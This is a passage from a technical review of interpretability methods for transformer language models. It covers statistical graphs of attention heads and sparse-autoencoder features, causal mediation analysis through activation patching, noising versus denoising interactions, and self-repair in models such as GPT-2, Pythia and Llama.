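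1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than kq/m.
3. Keep the first k links.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Links in one graph share components, so the guarantee is only approximate here.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also makes permutation tests practical. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which is too large for any pair of heads to pass the Bonferroni threshold. At q = 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg can accept links at that p-value if at least 21 pairs reach it.

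Both corrections deal only with false links that arise by chance. Imperfect regressions also produce false links, as described in section 4, and these pass any threshold once the sample is large enough.

### Graphs of sparse-autoencoder features

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applies the nodewise lasso to autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. It first screens out pairs of features that are unlikely to be related, then fits the regressions, and uses repeated sampling and null data to decide which links to keep. The graphs were sparse, stable and divided into modules, and many links joined features with related meanings. Some of the structure appeared in both general web text and a collection of biology texts, and some in only one. Neither the features' plain correlations nor the similarity of the directions they write to explained the graphs well.

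A preliminary experiment with a similar pipeline shows how much the null data matter. It used web text and a single autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. Only about 134 features were active on a typical token. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Correlate the features, discard correlations that fail a Benjamini–Hochberg test, and keep the strongest candidates for each feature.
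2. Predict each feature from its candidates with a lasso, choosing the penalty separately for each feature.
3. Keep a link only if each feature appears in the other's regression.
4. Repeat on 30 random samples of text. For each sample, run the same steps on a copy in which every feature's values are shuffled separately.
5. Count how many samples each link appears in, and compare with the counts from the shuffled copies.

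| Samples in which the link appears | Links found | Links expected by chance | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 or more | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 or more | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 or more | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 or more | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Running the pipeline once would produce a graph of mostly noise. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that 147,562 links appeared in exactly one sample. Chance alone would produce 194,292 such links, so there is no reason to believe any of them are real. Requiring a link to appear in a second sample removes nearly all the chance links, because with billions of possible pairs, chance rarely links the same pair twice.

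The 302 links found in every sample joined 227 features, 98 of them in the largest connected group. Smaller groups related to possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", relative clauses beginning with "which", "who" or "that", and the phrase "has been". Most of the tiny groups consisted of near-duplicates of one feature.

When two predictors are near-duplicates, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences between samples can change which one it keeps. A third feature may then be linked to one predictor in some samples and to the other in the rest, so that neither link passes a strict stability test even though the dependence is present in every sample.

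Shuffling each feature separately makes all of them independent, so the 3.5% estimates how many links would appear if no feature were related to any other, not how many of the links are indirect. In section 4's example, a feature active on 5% of tokens accounted for all of the dependence between two others, yet those two kept a correlation of 0.71 after linear regression on it. A false link like that would appear in sample after sample but never in the shuffled copies.

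The screening step also limits the graph because each regression conditions only on features that correlate with the target. A feature that matters only in combination with another, as in section 4's product example, has no such correlation, so it never becomes a candidate.

### The Ising model for features that are on or off

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) avoid the Gaussian assumption by recording only whether each feature is active. They look for groups of features that together represent a continuous concept. For example, in Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a ring, and different features respond to different parts of it. A curved shape like this is called a manifold.

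They argue that Gaussian methods would give misleading graphs for such features, which are never negative and are zero on most tokens. Many autoencoders also force a fixed number of features to be active at a time. Setting sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, they fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

with the first sum over pairs. The field hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ for its link to another feature. Couplings do for on–off variables what the precision matrix does for Gaussian ones: if the model is correct, Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when i and j are independent given all the others. When feature j switches on and nothing else changes, the odds that i is active are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ), so a coupling of 0.25 raises them by a factor of 2.7.

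Calculating the probabilities exactly would mean summing over every possible pattern of activity, which is infeasible for 32,768 features. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the pseudo-likelihood, the product of each feature's probability given all the others. This amounts to one logistic regression per feature, with the two estimates of each coupling constrained to be equal. They set the penalty using an information criterion that penalises each link, more heavily when there are more candidates. With 512 features and a million observations, a link has to reach roughly 4.5 standard errors to be included, so the criterion also corrects for multiple testing.

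They first tested the method on artificial data whose underlying structure was known. Each observation was the sum of points from four shapes, chosen from a set of 48 that included circles, spheres and spirals in a 128-dimensional space. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on this data and fitted the Ising model to the features. When the autoencoder allowed about 8 to 16 active features at a time, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the original shapes. With fewer or more active features, the blocks were weaker or broken up.

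In Llama-3.1-8B, the method grouped features for temperature, colour and political bias into separate communities. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

The sign of a coupling also indicates how features represent a shape. Features that jointly represent a whole shape have positive couplings, while features that each cover a separate part of it, such as one day of the week, have strongly negative ones because they are rarely active together. The autoencoders for Llama mostly showed a mixture, with many overlapping features for each shape. Bhalla and colleagues therefore call this kind of recovery possible but unreliable.

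Their evidence that conditioning helps is thin. They compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, but decoder similarity and Pearson correlation did not. Conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature is active when another is, separated them just as well as Ising couplings without holding any third feature fixed. The improvement over Pearson correlation may therefore come from recording features as on or off rather than from conditioning on other features.

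The link between zero couplings and conditional independence also requires every pattern of activity to be possible. If an autoencoder always activates exactly k features, as in the artificial data, most patterns are impossible, and the state of any feature can be worked out from the states of all the others. The autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used to find groups in Llama avoids this problem because it fixes only the average number of active features. However, the coupling model has no terms for three-way interactions, so it would give couplings of zero in the product example. Reducing a hub to on or off also discards its strength, which is a form of the measurement error in section 6.

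### What the maps hold fixed

| Study | What it holds fixed | Check against error | What can still create a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One residual-stream norm | Signals with randomised wave phases, random weights, shuffled labels | Other common inputs and all other heads |
| *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* | Other features that pass the screening | Repeated samples and null data | Nonlinear effects of other features, common causes outside the graph |
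| Bhalla and colleagues | Whether every other feature is active | A charge for each link, artificial data | The strength of other features, three-way interactions |
| Yin and colleagues | Components computed earlier | Known circuits | Unrecorded components, nonlinear effects |

Features of one autoencoder are all functions of the same activation vector, so a link between two of them describes how the model's representations vary together and cannot mean that one feature acts on the other. The connectomics study and CircuitLasso both include pairs of components in different layers, where one could influence the other. But the connectomics study does not separate influence from common input, and CircuitLasso can separate them only when the common causes are among the components it records.

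None of these studies tests a single named head as the hub between two others, and no other published study appears to. The connectomics study's recordings would be enough for a first attempt using norms on ordinary text. Testing the indirect-object circuit would require new recordings that measure the duplicate-token head at the second "John" and the S-inhibition head and name mover at the end of the sentence.

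## Testing mediation by intervening on the model

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a head's output partway through a run, lets the model continue, and records what changes. This can establish whether changing A changes B and whether the change passes through C, questions that recordings alone leave open. The method for dividing an effect among routes comes from causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and social scientists developed to study people.

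### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, defined these effects for nonlinear systems as well as linear ones. Let B(a, c) be the value of B when A is a and C is c, and let C(a) be the value C takes on its own when A is a. If a researcher changes A from its original value a to a new value a′, then:

total effect = B(a′, C(a′)) − B(a, C(a))

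natural direct effect = B(a′, C(a)) − B(a, C(a))

natural indirect effect = B(a, C(a′)) − B(a, C(a))

For the total effect, A changes and C responds. For the direct effect, A changes but C keeps its original value. For the indirect effect, A keeps its original value but C takes the value it would have had if A had changed.

To measure a controlled direct effect, the researcher instead fixes C at a chosen value and compares B under both values of A. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no value of C blocks the direct route from A to B.

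The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in other systems. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The natural direct effect is zero, because it is defined with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the natural indirect effect is also zero. The total effect is still a full recovery, due entirely to the combination of the drug and aspirin.

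Natural effects are hard to measure in people because they depend on how the same person would respond with and without treatment. Researchers can rarely observe both responses under the same conditions, so they must rely on assumptions. With a language model, they can run the same prompt any number of times, and nothing differs between runs except what they change.

### Four experiments on a transformer

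Take the heads from section 3's example: a duplicate-token head (A), an S-inhibition head (C) and a name mover (B). The researcher needs an original prompt, such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and a second prompt without the repetition, in which Alice gives the drink. After running both and recording every head, the researcher returns to the original prompt and makes four changes, one at a time:

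1. Replace A's output with its output on the second prompt, let everything else respond, and record B. The change in B is the total effect of A. Record C's new value as well.
2. Replace A's output in the same way, but hold C at its original value. The change in B is the natural direct effect, meaning everything that bypasses C.
3. Leave A alone and set C to the value recorded in experiment 1. The change in B is the natural indirect effect.
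4. Change A's output only where B reads it, and hold every other component at its original value. This is path patching, and it measures the single connection from A to B.

Experiment 3 has to use C's value from experiment 1. C's value on the second prompt reflects the influence of the induction heads as well as A's, because the induction heads have changed too. Patching in that value would measure how much of the difference between the prompts passes through C, rather than how much of A's effect does.

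Experiments 2 and 4 can also give different results, because when one S-inhibition head is held fixed, the other three can still carry A's signal. If experiment 2 shows a large effect and experiment 4 shows none, A affects B through mediators other than C. In this circuit, A and B work at different tokens, so A's output can reach B directly only through the keys and values that B reads at the second "John".

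A related method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), calculates all the direct connections at once. It replaces a model's MLP blocks with more interpretable features, then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation for a given prompt. This makes each direct connection linear, so its strength is the source feature's activity multiplied by a weight. The connections form a graph, in which indirect effects are paths with several steps. Perturbing features in the real model mostly produced the changes that the graphs predicted.

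Freezing attention leaves out any influence that works by changing where a head attends. S-inhibition heads act on name movers in this way, so a graph built this way would omit the most important step in this circuit.

The four experiments take little compute for a single hub but a lot for a search over many hubs. One patched run records every later head, so experiments 2 and 3 each need one run per prompt for every pair of A and C. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so the two experiments together need 3.8 million runs for 200 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 507,904 pairs, so they need 203 million runs of a much larger model. Residualisation needs only one run per prompt, so it is useful for choosing which hubs to test.

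### The worked example as a causal question

In section 3's example, A and C correlated at 0.8, B and C at 0.7, and A and B at 0.70. Conditioning on C removed 83% of the information that A and B shared, but the share of A's effect on B that passes through C depends on the causal structure.

Suppose first that A comes before C, C comes before B, all relationships are linear, and no unmeasured cause affects more than one of them. Then the regression coefficients from section 3 are causal effects. Raising A by one standard deviation raises C by 0.8 and directly raises B by 0.39. Each unit of C raises B by 0.14/0.36 = 0.39, so the indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.31. The total effect is 0.70, and 44% of it passes through C.

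The gap between 44% and 83% arises because residualisation removes both the route through C and the 64% of A's variance that C predicts, including variation that acts on B directly. The direct effect of 0.39 therefore appears as a covariance of only 0.36 × 0.39 = 0.14. Mutual information shrinks further because, for weak relationships, it is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation.

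Now suppose that C comes before A and affects both A and B. Changing A doesn't change C, so A's total effect on B is its direct effect of 0.39. The remaining 0.31 of the correlation comes from C as a common cause.

A third possibility is that some property of the prompt affects all three heads and no head affects another. If that property correlates at 0.89 with A, 0.89 with C and 0.78 with B, it produces the same three correlations.

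| Structure | Total effect of A on B | Direct effect | Indirect effect through C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A affects C, and both affect B | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| C affects A, and both affect B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| A property of the prompt drives all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a duplicate-token head and an S-inhibition head, layer order rules out the second structure but not the third. Experiment 1 distinguishes the first structure from the third because patching A changes B only in the first.

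### A dependence that seems to have no direct route

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, applied the distinction between total and direct effects to the indirect-object task. They studied Pythia, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, these models give the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one, and they recover as certain heads learn to suppress it. Dahiya and Blondin picked the most important suppressing head in each of three fully trained models and asked how much that head depends on the first MLP block.

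They first replaced the output of that block with its output on a matched prompt in which no name repeats. The suppressing head then paid less attention to the second mention of the name:

| Model | Attention before | Attention after | Share of the change carried by the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.0 |

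For the last column, Dahiya and Blondin added the change in the first block's output to the suppressing head's input and left everything else as it was. Attention did not change, and this direct route carried less than 0.1% of the block's effect on the model's preference between the two names. They conclude that the influence passes through intermediate components, which they did not identify.

Pythia's design may explain why the share is exactly zero, which is unusual for a continuous quantity. As *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* notes, each Pythia layer applies attention and the MLP block to the same input in parallel. The first MLP block therefore receives only each token's embedding, before any head has added information from other tokens. The matched prompts end with the same word, so the block's output at the end of the sentence is identical for both.

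Dahiya and Blondin describe isolating the block's contribution to the head's query, which the head computes at the end of the sentence. If they changed only the query, they added nothing, so the result had to be zero. The block could still affect the head directly through its key at the second mention, where the names do differ. The experiment clearly shows that the suppressing head depends on the first block, but changing the keys as well would better test whether the direct route matters.

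In the same study, a linear classifier could tell from the early 160M model's residual stream at the second mention of a name whether the name had appeared before. However, the direction it used did not cause the model's wrong preference. If it had, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when the researchers subtracted four times as much. Removing random directions changed accuracy little.

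### Interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Most patching studies treat the prompt as the cause and the model's answer as the outcome, and measure how much of the effect passes through one component, M. Let x be the original prompt, x′ a second prompt, and Y(x, M(x′)) the output when the model processes x but M's activation is taken from a run on x′.

Noising puts the second prompt's activation into the original run and measures the loss:

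noising effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))

Denoising puts the original activation into the second run and measures the gain:

denoising effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

Many researchers have assumed that both measure M's own contribution. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that they differ by an interaction term:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It is positive when the rest of the original run strengthens M's effect and negative when it weakens it.

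Papers use "natural indirect effect" for different interventions. Pearl's natural indirect effect corresponds to denoising, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), an information-theoretic treatment, keeps that definition. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses the term for noising and calls the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) traces "pure" and "total" to Robins and Greenland, who defined such effects in 1992, before Pearl. A reader comparing studies has to check which run supplied the rest of the model's activations.

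#### Why interaction is common

In a transformer, every component has a bypass, made up of the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so M's effect depends on what else the sum contains. If the second prompt changes M's output by δ(M) and the bypass by δ(B), then

interaction = δ(M)ᵀ H δ(B)

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the component does not change, if the bypass does not change, or if later layers respond to the two changes additively. It is usually small when the two prompts are very similar.

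*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured this by ranking every head by its noising effect and again by its denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Task and second prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
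| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year ("Greater-Than") | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three different names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three different names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Closely matched prompts make the results agree, but they can also hide part of the circuit. When the second prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, and all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking. When the second prompt uses three different names, one of these heads ranks second.

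Testing on some standard models would not reveal the problem. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into small transformers. In 99 of the 129 Tracr models examined, the interaction was zero for every component and input, because Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. A patching method that works on compiled models may therefore fail on trained ones.

#### Heads in the indirect-object circuit

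The largest experiment used 1,000 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 Small, and the second prompt in each pair had three different names. The outcome was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
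| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect. Its output strongly favours the right name when the rest of the model has no information about that name. In the original run, other heads make up for most of the effect of losing it. L9H6 even seems harmful in the noising experiment, although it pushes the answer in the right direction.

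The duplicate-token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. Denoising inserts their output, which encodes the position of a repeated name, into a prompt about three other people. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in that prompt, so this information cannot favour one over the other. These heads matter only in combination with others, so an analyst who used denoising alone would miss most of them.

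These are averages, and the results vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average.

#### Interactions between pairs of heads

Patching two heads together can also have a different effect from the sum of patching each alone. The difference is their cross-interaction, which measures how much patching one head changes the effect of patching the other. This is close to a hub test, because removing a mediator should weaken the effect of the heads that act through it.

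*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, as expected if the earlier heads act through the later ones. The largest in magnitude was −0.503, between L5H5 and L8H6. Patching L5H5 normally reduces performance by 1.08, but by only 0.58 when L8H6 is disabled, so nearly half of L5H5's effect on the answer depends on L8H6.

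L5H5's cross-interactions with all four S-inhibition heads sum to −1.01, or 94% of L5H5's effect. For the duplicate-token head L3H0, the sum is 82% of the head's effect. These sums ignore interactions among three or more heads, but they suggest that the S-inhibition heads together carry most of the signal and that no single one does, as expected from section 1.

Cross-interactions can also reveal backups. Noising L10H2, a backup name mover, has an effect of 0.05 normally and 0.31 when the three name movers are disabled. But for three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, the effect hardly changes. Much of the compensation may instead come from the negative name mover L10H7, whose effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are disabled.

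The effect of patching a whole group of heads can reverse depending on which other components are active. Patching the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is disabled, so those heads help the answer in the first case and harm it in the second.

MLP blocks, like attention heads, can act as backups for each other. On the later-year task, patching the second MLP block lowers the score by 0.37 and patching the third lowers it by 0.52, but patching both lowers it by 1.11. Each partly compensates for the other, so testing them one at a time understates their importance.

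The same issue arises in a test of three heads. Experiments 1 to 3 are enough to calculate the interaction, which equals the total effect minus the direct and indirect effects. If the interaction is large, no single percentage describes how much of A's effect passes through C.

### Self-repair

The compensation in the indirect-object circuit is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for a component that a researcher has removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each attention head, they compared its direct effect (how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token) with the change in that score after they replaced its output with one from unrelated text.

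If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of all the models they tested. It was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the score rose after they replaced a helpful head.

Some of the compensation comes from normalisation, not from other heads. Before calculating its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else counts for more. If S and S′ are that number before and after the change, then

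change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

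Components can also partly erase what earlier ones wrote. Suppose P adds x to a score, and a later component N reads P and subtracts 0.7x. Removing P also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. But if some earlier component drives both P and N, and N does not read P, removing P lowers the score by the full x. We can distinguish the two cases with a single ablation but not from recordings, because P and N have the same negative correlation in both.

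### Clean-up heads

Elhage and colleagues suggested that models might erase information from the residual stream once later layers no longer need it. Researchers have since found that six heads in the third layer of a four-layer transformer together remove about 90% of what one head in the first layer wrote. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what those six heads read, most of the removal stopped.

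Direct and total effects differ when one component cleans up another's output. Suppose A writes a signal, C cancels it, and B comes later. Path patching changes A's output only where B reads it and holds C fixed, so B seems to depend strongly on A. If the researcher instead patches A and lets C respond, C cancels the new signal too, and B barely changes. Both results are correct, because the first describes the direct connection from A to B and the second describes what happens in the model as a whole.

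As with the opposing routes in section 5, someone who checks only the total effect would conclude that A and B are unrelated.

### Activations the model would never produce

Patching can create combinations of activations that no prompt produces. Experiment 2 is designed to do this, since A gets its value from one prompt while C keeps its value from another. If A and C normally move together, B's response to the mismatch may reveal little about how B behaves on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of such unnatural states.

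Dahiya and Blondin show that an effect can come from disruption alone. Early in the 160M model's training, they replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the name with its value from a prompt that had a different name in that position. This improved the logit difference by 0.953, and using a random vector of the same length instead improved it by 0.920. At the end of training, the two replacements lowered the logit difference by 4.123 and 4.126. The location matters, but the new name contributed almost nothing to either result.

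The choice of replacement can also change the size of an effect. In the early 2.8B model, replacing the first MLP blocks' outputs with those from matched prompts raised accuracy from 29.7% to 60.3%, while replacing them with their averages raised it only to 46.7%.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, met a similar problem in a small transformer that identifies particles from the debris of collisions. Setting either of two heads, L0H1 and L1H3, to zero lowered the model's confidence in the right answer by about 1.5. But when they patched each head's original output into a run on altered data, L0H1 scored +4.25 and L1H3 scored −2.48, where +1 means full recovery of the original output. They conclude that L1H3 is useful only when L0H1 has already supplied its signal. In support, they found that adding L1H3 to a circuit that already contained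 L0H1 and three other heads gave the largest improvement of any later addition.

The scores are less convincing. Rai and Ganguly divide by the difference between the original and altered runs, which averaged only −0.068. A score of +4.25 therefore corresponds to a change of about 0.3 in the output, much less than the effect of setting the head to zero. The signs stayed the same with a second way of altering the data, but a third, adding random noise, did not work with this score at all.

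Even the question of whether a component matters may have no single answer. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of each head in several Llama models by a number between 0 and 1, learned to give the best predictions on a task. One version of the training slightly favoured keeping heads, and another slightly favoured removing them. They counted a head as helpful if it stayed on despite the pressure to remove it.

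They repeated this ten times for each model and task, from different random starting points. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one repetition. On grammar and common-sense tasks, fewer than 5% helped in every repetition in most models. On mathematics, the share was between 18% and 38%. Different sets of heads can therefore be enough for the same task, and whether a given head matters depends on which others remain active.

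### Making the interventions more reliable

Researchers have practical answers to most of these problems. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting components to zero, since this changes the length of the residual stream most. Freezing the normalisation while patching prevents that form of compensation, and path patching stops intermediate components from responding. Each of these measures also moves the experiment further from the model's natural behaviour, so the ordinary patching result is still worth reporting.

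They also argue that self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because importance is concentrated in a few heads and partial compensation should not make an important head look unimportant. The indirect-object results are less reassuring, since one backup head, L9H0, ranks 12th by denoising and 128th by noising. Running both experiments is a simple safeguard, because a large difference between their rankings suggests that the result depends on the rest of the model.

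To show that A acts on B, it is better to record B itself than only the final answer, because compensation after B cannot then hide A's effect on B, although compensation between A and B still can. If several components may carry the same signal, as the four S-inhibition heads may, the researcher should hold them all fixed together.

A random vector of the same length is a useful control for disruption. A better test is whether the outcome follows the content of the patch. Dahiya and Blondin did this test on heads they suspected of copying the repeated name. At the name's first mention, they changed only the values those heads read, substituting values for another name. The heads then supported the new name, which disruption alone would not explain.

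To measure how much those heads contributed, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their average over many prompts without a repeated name. They used an average because outputs from a single prompt would have introduced a particular competing name. The replacement improved the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80 in four early models.

Estimated intervention effects need error bars for the same reasons that correlations do. For the smallest of those improvements, 0.18, resampling individual items gave a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.25. Resampling the sentence templates first widened the interval to 0.004 to 0.36, because the prompts came from only four groups of templates.

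The need for matched prompts is the main practical limit. They are easy to write for a sentence about Mary and John, but Nam and colleagues point out that two competition mathematics problems may have no template in common. Gating works without matched prompts, but it measures each head's importance to the task, not the route from A to B. Residualisation also works on any text, so on open-ended tasks it may be the only one of these methods that can provide evidence about a particular hub, though that evidence is still statistical.

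### When the two kinds of result agree and disagree

There is no published test on three named heads, so the table lists the expected outcomes and the most likely reason for each. "Holding C" means keeping C at its original value while patching A.

| Residualised result | Interventional result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| C removes the dependence between A and B | Patching A changes B, and holding C prevents this | The results agree: C mediates |
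| C removes part of the dependence | Patching A changes B, and holding C reduces the change | The results agree: C mediates in part, and a direct route or another mediator carries the rest |
| C removes the dependence | Patching A does not change B | C is a common cause, or an earlier cause drives both A and C |
| C removes the dependence | Patching A changes B just as much when C is held | C is an idle copy of A |
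| Dependence remains after removing C | Patching A changes B, and holding C prevents this | The recording of C misses part of its signal, C has a curved effect, or A and B share another cause |
| Dependence appears only after removing C | Patching A does not change B, whether or not C is held | C is a collider or a descendant of one, or the link comes from M-bias |
| Dependence appears only after removing C | Patching A changes B only when C is held | C cancels A's signal, as a clean-up head does |
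| No linear dependence before or after removing C | Patching A changes B | C reverses the sign of A's effect, or A hardly varies in the sample |
| A strongly predicts the model's answer | Noising A has little effect, but denoising has a large one | Self-repair or a backup component |
| Any | A random vector in place of A changes B as much as the real patch | The patch disrupts the model, and the content of A's signal may not matter |
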